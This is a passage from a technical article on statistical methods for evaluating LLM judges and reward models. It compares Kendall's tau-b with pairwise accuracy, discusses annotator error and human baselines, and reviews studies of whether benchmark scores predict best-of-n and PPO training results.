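Drawing single responses instead of whole prompts would put copies of the same response into a list, creating ties that neither the judge nor the annotators gave. If several prompts come from one conversation, they should be drawn together.

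Scoring two judges on the same prompts gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because judges tend to do poorly on the same prompts. Suppose two judges have mean tau-b values of 0.50 and 0.53, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, and their per-prompt values have a correlation of 0.6. Each judge's interval is about ±0.027, so the intervals overlap. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.006 to 0.054, which excludes zero, whereas without the pairing it would run from −0.008 to 0.068. Overlapping error bars on a leaderboard therefore don't rule out a real difference.

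Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero requires about 400 prompts if the true lead is 0.05 and about 2,500 if it is 0.02. A true lead of 0.0004, the size of the one in LongJudgeBench, would require about six million.

For a fixed number of responses, using more prompts often gives a more precise average tau-b than using longer lists. Tau-b on each prompt is more precise with twenty responses than with seven, but the same total covers about a third as many prompts. If the judge's true tau-b varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 5,900 responses give the average a standard error of roughly 0.015 when split into lists of seven and 0.020 when split into lists of twenty.

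Resampling prompts doesn't capture the judge's own randomness. Repeated runs can measure that randomness, but they don't reveal bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges and found two whose verdicts were highly repeatable (above 0.95) but strongly affected by the order of the responses. A narrow interval around such a judge's score would not reveal this bias.

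### Errors in the gold ranking

Suppose annotators reverse a pair with probability e, regardless of how the judge orders it. Without ties, this multiplies the judge's expected tau by 1 − 2e. If annotators get 10% of pairs wrong, a perfect judge scores 0.8, and a judge whose tau with the true order is 0.5 scores 0.4. More prompts will narrow the confidence interval around 0.4 but won't move it to 0.5. The gap between two judges shrinks by the same factor, so at this error rate, detecting it takes over 50% more prompts.

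Having more annotators per response helps. If each annotator independently gets 20% of pairs wrong, a majority vote of three gets 10.4% wrong, and a perfect judge's tau-b rises from 0.6 to 0.79.

The true order is unknown, but agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of their error rate e. If two annotators make errors independently and have the same error rate on every pair, their expected tau with each other is (1 − 2e)². At 10% errors this is 0.64, and a perfect judge's expected tau against either annotator is the square root of that, 0.8. In practice some pairs are harder than others. If the annotators' expected tau with each other is still 0.64, a perfect judge's expected tau is then between 0.64 and 0.8, as long as the annotators are right at least half the time on each pair. A judge can therefore agree with an annotator more closely than a second annotator does and still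 score no higher than a perfect judge would.

All this assumes that the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's. If both favour long responses, the errors raise the judge's tau instead of lowering it.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) treats agreement between different scientists as the minimum for a reliable model. In its test, models predict individual scientists' preferences between research ideas. The best of three leading reward models from RewardBench got 49% of pairs right on novelty, 55% on probability and 53% on feasibility. Noisy labels can't fully explain these scores, because a model trained on such preferences reached 69% on novelty in biology.

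Weak agreement can also be statistically clear. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated dataset with the same name, five professional designers ranked four AI-generated images for each of 80 prompts per criterion. The mean tau between two designers was 0.10 for colour harmony and 0.22 for whether the image contained the right text. If the designers had ranked at random, the standard error of these means would be 0.017, so even 0.10 is clearly above chance. But by the square-root rule, a judge that matched most designers' preferences would score at most about 0.32 against a single designer on colour harmony. A tau-b of 0.3 would therefore be excellent on that criterion, even though it would be poor on a task where the tau between people is 0.9.

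### Measuring a human baseline

A human baseline should measure the same thing as the judge's score. The straightforward method is to have people who did not contribute to the gold ranking assess the same responses, then calculate their tau-b with the same formula, prompts and treatment of ties. IF-RewardBench's human score of 0.755 is a useful comparison for judges that did the same checklist task. The human baseline also has sampling error, so the gap between judge and human needs its own confidence interval, calculated from the resampled prompts.

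A common mistake is to compare people with a consensus that includes their own votes. Zhu and colleagues report that a single designer agrees with the majority of the other four on 74.1% of pairs, but their formula counts the designer's own vote. The vote splits show how much difference this makes:

| Votes | Share of pairs | Agreement with own vote included | Agreement with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
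| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The last column counts a 2–2 tie among the other four as half right. On a 3–2 pair, three of the designers face such a tie and the other two face a 3–1 majority against them, so the average score is 0.3. With their own votes included, five people voting at random would appear to agree with the majority 69% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' best model reached 61.1%, far below 74.1% but close to 60.2%. The comparison with 60.2% slightly favours the model, because it predicted the majority of five votes instead of four.

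*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares four LLM judges with a panel of reviewers on 70 research proposals and uses the agreement between single reviewers and the panel as its baseline. That baseline is fair only if each reviewer is compared with the rest of the panel.

The opposite mistake is to score the judge against cleaner labels than the people were scored against. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that act in the physical world, two experts assessed 400 responses and then settled their disagreements. The judges' scores measure agreement with the settled labels, but the human figure measures agreement between the experts' first verdicts. If each expert were independently wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, they would agree 82% of the time. A judge with the same error rate would agree with the settled labels 90% of the time if those labels were all correct, so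 it would look better than the experts despite being equally accurate.

Baselines in percentages also need a correction for chance. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots, judges' raw agreement fell by 33 to 41 points when converted to Cohen's kappa, which is zero at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Tau-b needs no correction because its chance level is already zero. A judge's tau-b therefore can't be compared directly with a human accuracy of 77%.

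### Comparing two gold samples

Another way to estimate how high tau could be is to split the gold data, build a ranking from each part and compare the two. For within-prompt tau-b, the natural split is between annotators. The result somewhat understates the reliability of the full gold ranking, because each half averages over fewer annotators. For system-level tau, splitting the prompts shows how stable the ranking of models is.

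Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, use the second kind of split. Their tool searches more than 20 benchmark suites for test questions on a subject the user describes. To see whether the questions it finds rank models the way a dedicated benchmark does, they tested eight models and calculated three correlations, averaged over 50 random draws:

- the ranking from the retrieved questions against the ranking from an equally large sample of the dedicated, or gold, benchmark
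- the ranking from a gold sample of that size against the ranking from the full gold benchmark
- the rankings from two such gold samples against each other

The third correlation, gold-to-gold repeatability, is the best comparison for the first because both sides have the same sampling error. Diddee and colleagues instead measure divergence by subtracting the first from the second. This makes the retrieved questions look slightly worse than they are, since the full benchmark has less sampling error and also contains the sample. The bias seems small on most subjects, where the second and third correlations were close. Small samples alone can't explain the disagreement, because the first correlation was often much lower and sometimes negative.

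With only eight models, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.07, however many questions are used to score the models. More questions make each model's score more precise. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, propose estimating the expected tau between an observed ranking of systems and the true ranking, which no one can observe. Without ties, this expectation is the average of 2p − 1 over all pairs, where p is the probability that the observed order of a pair is correct.

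Search engine research has studied annotator disagreement for decades, mostly through TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In one experiment, NIST collected three independent sets of relevance judgments for 48 search topics and ranked the systems using different combinations of them. The mean tau between the rankings was 0.938, according to NIST's slides, so about 97% of system pairs kept their order. In *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, Voorhees and Tice found that assessors also legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered a question. NIST reports that rankings based on single assessors had a mean tau of 0.963 with each other and 0.956 with the ranking from the settled judgments.

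Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on 43 search queries from 2019, with two new annotators for each query. The original and new annotators agreed poorly on single passages, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.28 on a four-grade scale. Yet system rankings based on the new judgments were close to the original rankings, with a mean tau of 0.879. Sampling from all three sets of judgments raised the mean tau to 0.897, partly because the samples then included some of the original judgments they were compared with.

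The annotators' disagreements, like judges' errors, mostly cancelled out in the systems' averages. High agreement between annotators at the system level is therefore no evidence that their rankings of single responses are reliable.

Even at the system level, several systems based on large language models lost places under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators as a search engine, ranking passages by the annotators' average grades and scoring that ranking against the original judgments. That ranking scored 0.81 on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is ideal, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may have fitted the original annotators' particular opinions instead of becoming better at search.

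## Whether tau-b or accuracy predicts results in use

A good measure gives high scores to judges that work well in use. To test a measure, researchers score several judges with it, use each judge to select responses or train a model, and grade the resulting responses or model. They correlate the scores with the grades across judges. Each judge is one data point, so a study with few judges gives an imprecise answer however many prompts it uses.

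### A comparison on simulated preferences

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared tau-b and accuracy directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. (This Wen is not the Wen of IF-RewardBench.) They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served as the gold standard for the other nine, which made 90 pairings. Grading this way takes little effort, but the gold preferences are simulated.

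The researchers used each reward model in two ways: for best-of-n with n = 1,280, and for training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The outcome was the share of the possible gain:

share = (quality with tested reward model − starting quality) / (quality with gold reward model − starting quality).

The gold reward model grades quality throughout. If optimizing for the gold scores raises average quality from 1 to 3, and optimizing for the tested reward model raises it from 1 to 2, the tested model achieves 50% of the gold model's gain.

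For the main comparison, they sampled five responses to each of 2,733 prompts from RewardBench and calculated each measure within prompts. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the outcome, averaged over 64 random draws of the responses:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's xi, a newer rank coefficient | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Share of the possible gain in best-of-5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
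| Tau-b | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Tau-b is slightly ahead of accuracy on the same five responses, by 0.009 and 0.015, but the two measures are almost equivalent here. Every prompt has ten pairs, so without ties both would rank the reward models identically and have the same correlation with the outcome. Wen, Lou and colleagues describe ties as rare. The gaps must come from those few ties or from a difference in how they calculated the two measures. Both gaps are also smaller than the variation between draws, which was 0.015 to 0.019.

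Using five responses instead of two made more difference. This partly reflects the larger amount of data, but five responses also did better when the total number of responses was fixed, at least on small test sets. Two responses make one pair, while five make ten. Extending the earlier calculation, which split about 5,900 responses into lists of seven or twenty, gives these standard errors:

| Responses per prompt | Standard error of mean tau-b |
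|---|---|
| 2 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.020 |

People need more comparisons to sort five responses than two, which reduces the advantage of longer lists. When the number of simulated comparisons was fixed, longer lists still helped predict best-of-n results, though the benefit soon levelled off if that number was small. Longer lists made no clear difference for PPO.

The choice of test data mattered more than the choice of statistic. Plain accuracy on RewardBench's original pairs had a correlation of 0.753 with best-of-n results, higher than any measure in the table above, but its correlation with PPO results was only 0.610, lower than that of any rank measure. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts.

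The PPO figures are also noisy. The main experiment gave a correlation of 0.610 without a penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. In a separate test of that penalty, the correlation without it was 0.484. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is far larger than the gap between tau-b and accuracy.

### How much of an apparent gain is real

Wen, Lou and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict in a simple case. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting for high scores then favours responses with lucky noise as well as good ones, so only part of the apparent gain is real. If the gold scores and the noise are both normally distributed, the real part is

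real share = variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of noise).

They calculated the relation between this share and accuracy numerically. In terms of tau without ties, it has a short formula, which follows from the normal distribution:

real share = sin²(90° × tau).

| Tau | Accuracy | Real share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 90% |

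By this formula, a judge with a tau of 0.2 is a poor target for heavy optimization, even though it orders 60% of pairs correctly. But some results in the experiment were far from the prediction. The gold score hardly ever fell as selection became stronger with one gold standard, but with another it fell for nearly every reward model, which can't happen if the errors are independent noise. Some reward models must have had systematic errors that strong selection exploited, and neither tau nor accuracy distinguishes those from harmless errors.

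Symmetry also limits how well tau and accuracy can predict training results. Without ties, swapping which of two reward models is the gold standard leaves both measures unchanged, but it changed the training results.

### Human votes on nine trained models

Also in October 2024, Frick and colleagues published Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark they checked against human votes. They used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one copy per reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the top-scored response, as the better one, with a response at a randomly chosen rank, as the worse one. They then trained each copy on its reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization.

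Chatbot Arena users compared the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes over six days, about 190 for each pair of models. The table sets the resulting Arena scores beside two of the benchmark's measures:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Kendall correlation | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.821 | 1216 |
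| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.779 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.568 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.516 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.768 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.716 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.842 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.558 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.684 | 1172 |

The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models did not improve it. Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the Arena score (Pearson correlation of 0.71 in the figures above) and that the Kendall correlation had almost no relation to it (0.06).

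The Kendall correlation here is the system-level tau for 20 language models, but direct preference optimization depends on how well the reward model orders responses to the same prompt, so this is weaker evidence against Kendall's coefficient than it looks.

The accuracy figure is much closer to within-prompt tau-b. The test data have one pair of responses per prompt and leave out human ties, so for reward models that never tie, within-prompt tau-b would have the same correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score. The study compared agreement on single responses with agreement on whole models, and agreement on single responses predicted training results better.

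The benchmark's results for LLM judges show how far apart the two can be:

| Judge | Accuracy on response pairs | System-level Kendall | Model pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro-001 with the Arena-Hard prompt | 62.57% | 0.8526 | 176 of 190 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet with the AlpacaEval prompt | 65.34% | 0.7158 | 163 of 190 |

Claude agreed with people on more response pairs, but Gemini ranked the 20 models better. Gemini's errors must have cancelled out more in the totals. Accuracy and rank correlation diverged further for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest accuracy and the highest Kendall correlation of the nine reward models used for training. The model trained with it did no better than the untrained one.

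Nine reward models are too few for precise estimates. The correlation is 0.71 for accuracy (usual 95% interval 0.08 to 0.93) and 0.06 for Kendall's tau (−0.63 to 0.70). Leaving out Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B alone changes the correlations to 0.65 and 0.27. The study also used only one starting model and one training method.

A reward model's performance on its weakest categories of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, predicted the Arena score better than its average performance did, probably because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. Accuracy on these weakest categories had a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena score. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena score among these nine reward models, all of them popular or high-scoring. A benchmark that separates good reward models from bad ones may therefore not help in choosing between good ones.

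### Perfect order and slow training

Later work studied properties that no rank measure captures. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly.

The cause is low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write. Suppose a language model has four equally likely responses to a prompt. In the simplest form of policy gradient training, the push towards each response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Two reward models might score the responses as follows:

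| Response | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| X | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Y | −0.4 | −0.004 |
| Z | −0.8 | −0.008 |

If the gold order is W, X, Y, Z, both reward models have an accuracy of 100% and a tau-b of 1. But the push towards W is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 with A and only 0.002 with B. Multiplying all of B's scores by 100 would fix this example, but it isn't a general solution because B may already use the rest of its range for terrible responses that the language model almost never writes.

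Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

variance^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, so they also ran experiments. ArmoRM, a published reward model, served as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. With each, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, after adjusting all the reward models to a common scale. For comparison, they also trained it directly on the gold scores. The table covers four of the six reward models and the gold scores:

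| Source of the scores | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Half on Pythia's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed scores improved results much more slowly than some of the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of those less accurate models worked better than the gold scores. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because one of the six was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy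 had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the gold reward stops rising sooner and may start to fall. Razin and colleagues also found that which of four published reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained, partly because reward variance depends on the responses the language model tends to write.

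Neither tau-b nor accuracy can detect low variance in a reward model's scores, because both ignore the size of score differences. Low variance does no harm in best-of-n, where a reward model that orders every pair correctly always picks the best response. It should also do less harm in training methods that rescale the scores within each group of responses, as the original version of group relative policy optimization does.

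### Good at selecting, poor at training

In June 2025, Malik and colleagues tested whether accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts results in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Because it covers 113 reward models, this correlation is much firmer evidence than one across nine.

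The correlation may not extend to stronger language models. Malik and colleagues also tried generating responses with stronger models, but more of the 16 responses were correct, which left less room for a reward model to improve the results. They chose the weaker model because it gave a clearer signal. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

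For training, they used PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Some reward models also started from a Tulu model, while others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The table shows six of the 17, with the average test score for each use:

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
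|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, deliberately poor | Tulu only | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The language model scored 54.1 before training. The reward model in the first row had the highest RewardBench 2 score and the highest best-of-16 result of the 17 reward models, but training with it barely improved the language model. Reward models from the Tulu family were trained on data that included the source of the prompts. PPO with any of them that scored 49.8 or higher on the benchmark brought the language model to about 60, but the benchmark didn't predict which of these would do best.

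A better statistic on the same verdicts probably wouldn't solve this. The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 at selecting among Tulu's own responses, so poor judgment of those responses can't easily explain its failure in training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored the reward models on other accuracy benchmarks. They recommend using a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train a new reward model, starting from the language model that the new one will train, instead of using the published reward model directly.

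### A best-of-8 test for IF-RewardBench

Wen, Niu and colleagues tested IF-RewardBench, their March 2026 benchmark scored by tau-b, against results in use. They collected 300 new instructions from an online chat service and had one of 16 language models write eight responses to each. Fifteen judges each chose a response to every instruction, and annotators determined how many constraints the chosen responses met. With overall judgment, the average share of constraints met ranged from 79.6% for the worst judge to 85.7% for the best.

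The researchers compared these results with the judges' scores on IF-RewardBench and three benchmarks scored by accuracy. They used Somers' D for the comparison and found that IF-RewardBench predicted the results best. Recalculating with tau-b from the published scores gives:

| Benchmark | Measure it uses | Overall judgment, 15 judges | Constraint checking, 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | Tau-b | 0.83 | 0.77 |
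| LLMBar, adversarial part | Accuracy on pairs | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Best-of-4 accuracy | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| IFBench | Accuracy on pairs | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The comparison on overall judgment covers 15 judges, or 105 pairs. IF-RewardBench put nine pairs in the wrong order, and the other benchmarks each put 19 to 22 in the wrong order. Some of these reversals mean little, because several judges' results differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on 300 instructions.

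IF-RewardBench's lead is smaller on constraint checking, even though it had an advantage there. Its constraint-checking scores come from the same checklist task as the best-of-8 results, while the other benchmarks' scores come from judges without a checklist.

The lead doesn't show that tau-b is the better statistic, because the benchmarks also differ in their data. IF-RewardBench and the best-of-8 test share a research team, an annotation procedure, and the 16 language models that wrote the responses. IF-RewardBench's instructions also include long conversations and system prompts, which the other three benchmarks lack.

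A fair test would score the same verdicts with both tau-b and accuracy. For overall judgment on IF-RewardBench, the two would probably predict results in use about equally well. If Wen, Niu and colleagues dropped the pairs without a gold order, and the judges' Elo scores seldom tied, accuracy averaged over instructions would rank the judges in almost the same order as tau-b and would also correlate at about 0.83 with the best-of-8 results. If they counted those pairs as gold ties, tau-b would differ from accuracy mainly by giving more weight to instructions with few ties.

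Tau-b and accuracy can differ more for LLM judges that give coarse scores. Tau-b can rise when such a judge ties more pairs, but best-of-n picks at random among responses tied for the top score, and such ties probably lowered recovery in Landesberg's best-of-4 study. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies in this section tests which measure better predicts results for judges that tie often.

### A test with six reward models

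Ma and colleagues checked *Personalized RewardBench* in a similar way in 2026. Six reward models each selected from 16 responses by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and then trained it with PPO. A larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's stated preferences. The researchers then compared the ranking of the six reward models by benchmark accuracy with their ranking by these results:

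| Benchmark | Spearman, best-of-16 | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 0.257 | 0.371 |
| Chatbot Arena, personalized | 0.086 | 0.029 |
| PRISM, personalized | 0.086 | 0.143 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts results much better than the other two. But six reward models have only 720 possible orders, and a random order reaches a Spearman correlation of at least 0.257 about a third of the time and at least 0.371 about a quarter of the time. Their confidence intervals cover the uncertainty in each reward model's accuracy, which is fairly small with about a thousand pairs per subject. They omit the uncertainty from having only six reward models, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the correlation.

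The study's results can't show that accuracy is a better predictor than tau-b either, because with one pair per prompt and no ties, both metrics would rank the six reward models identically.
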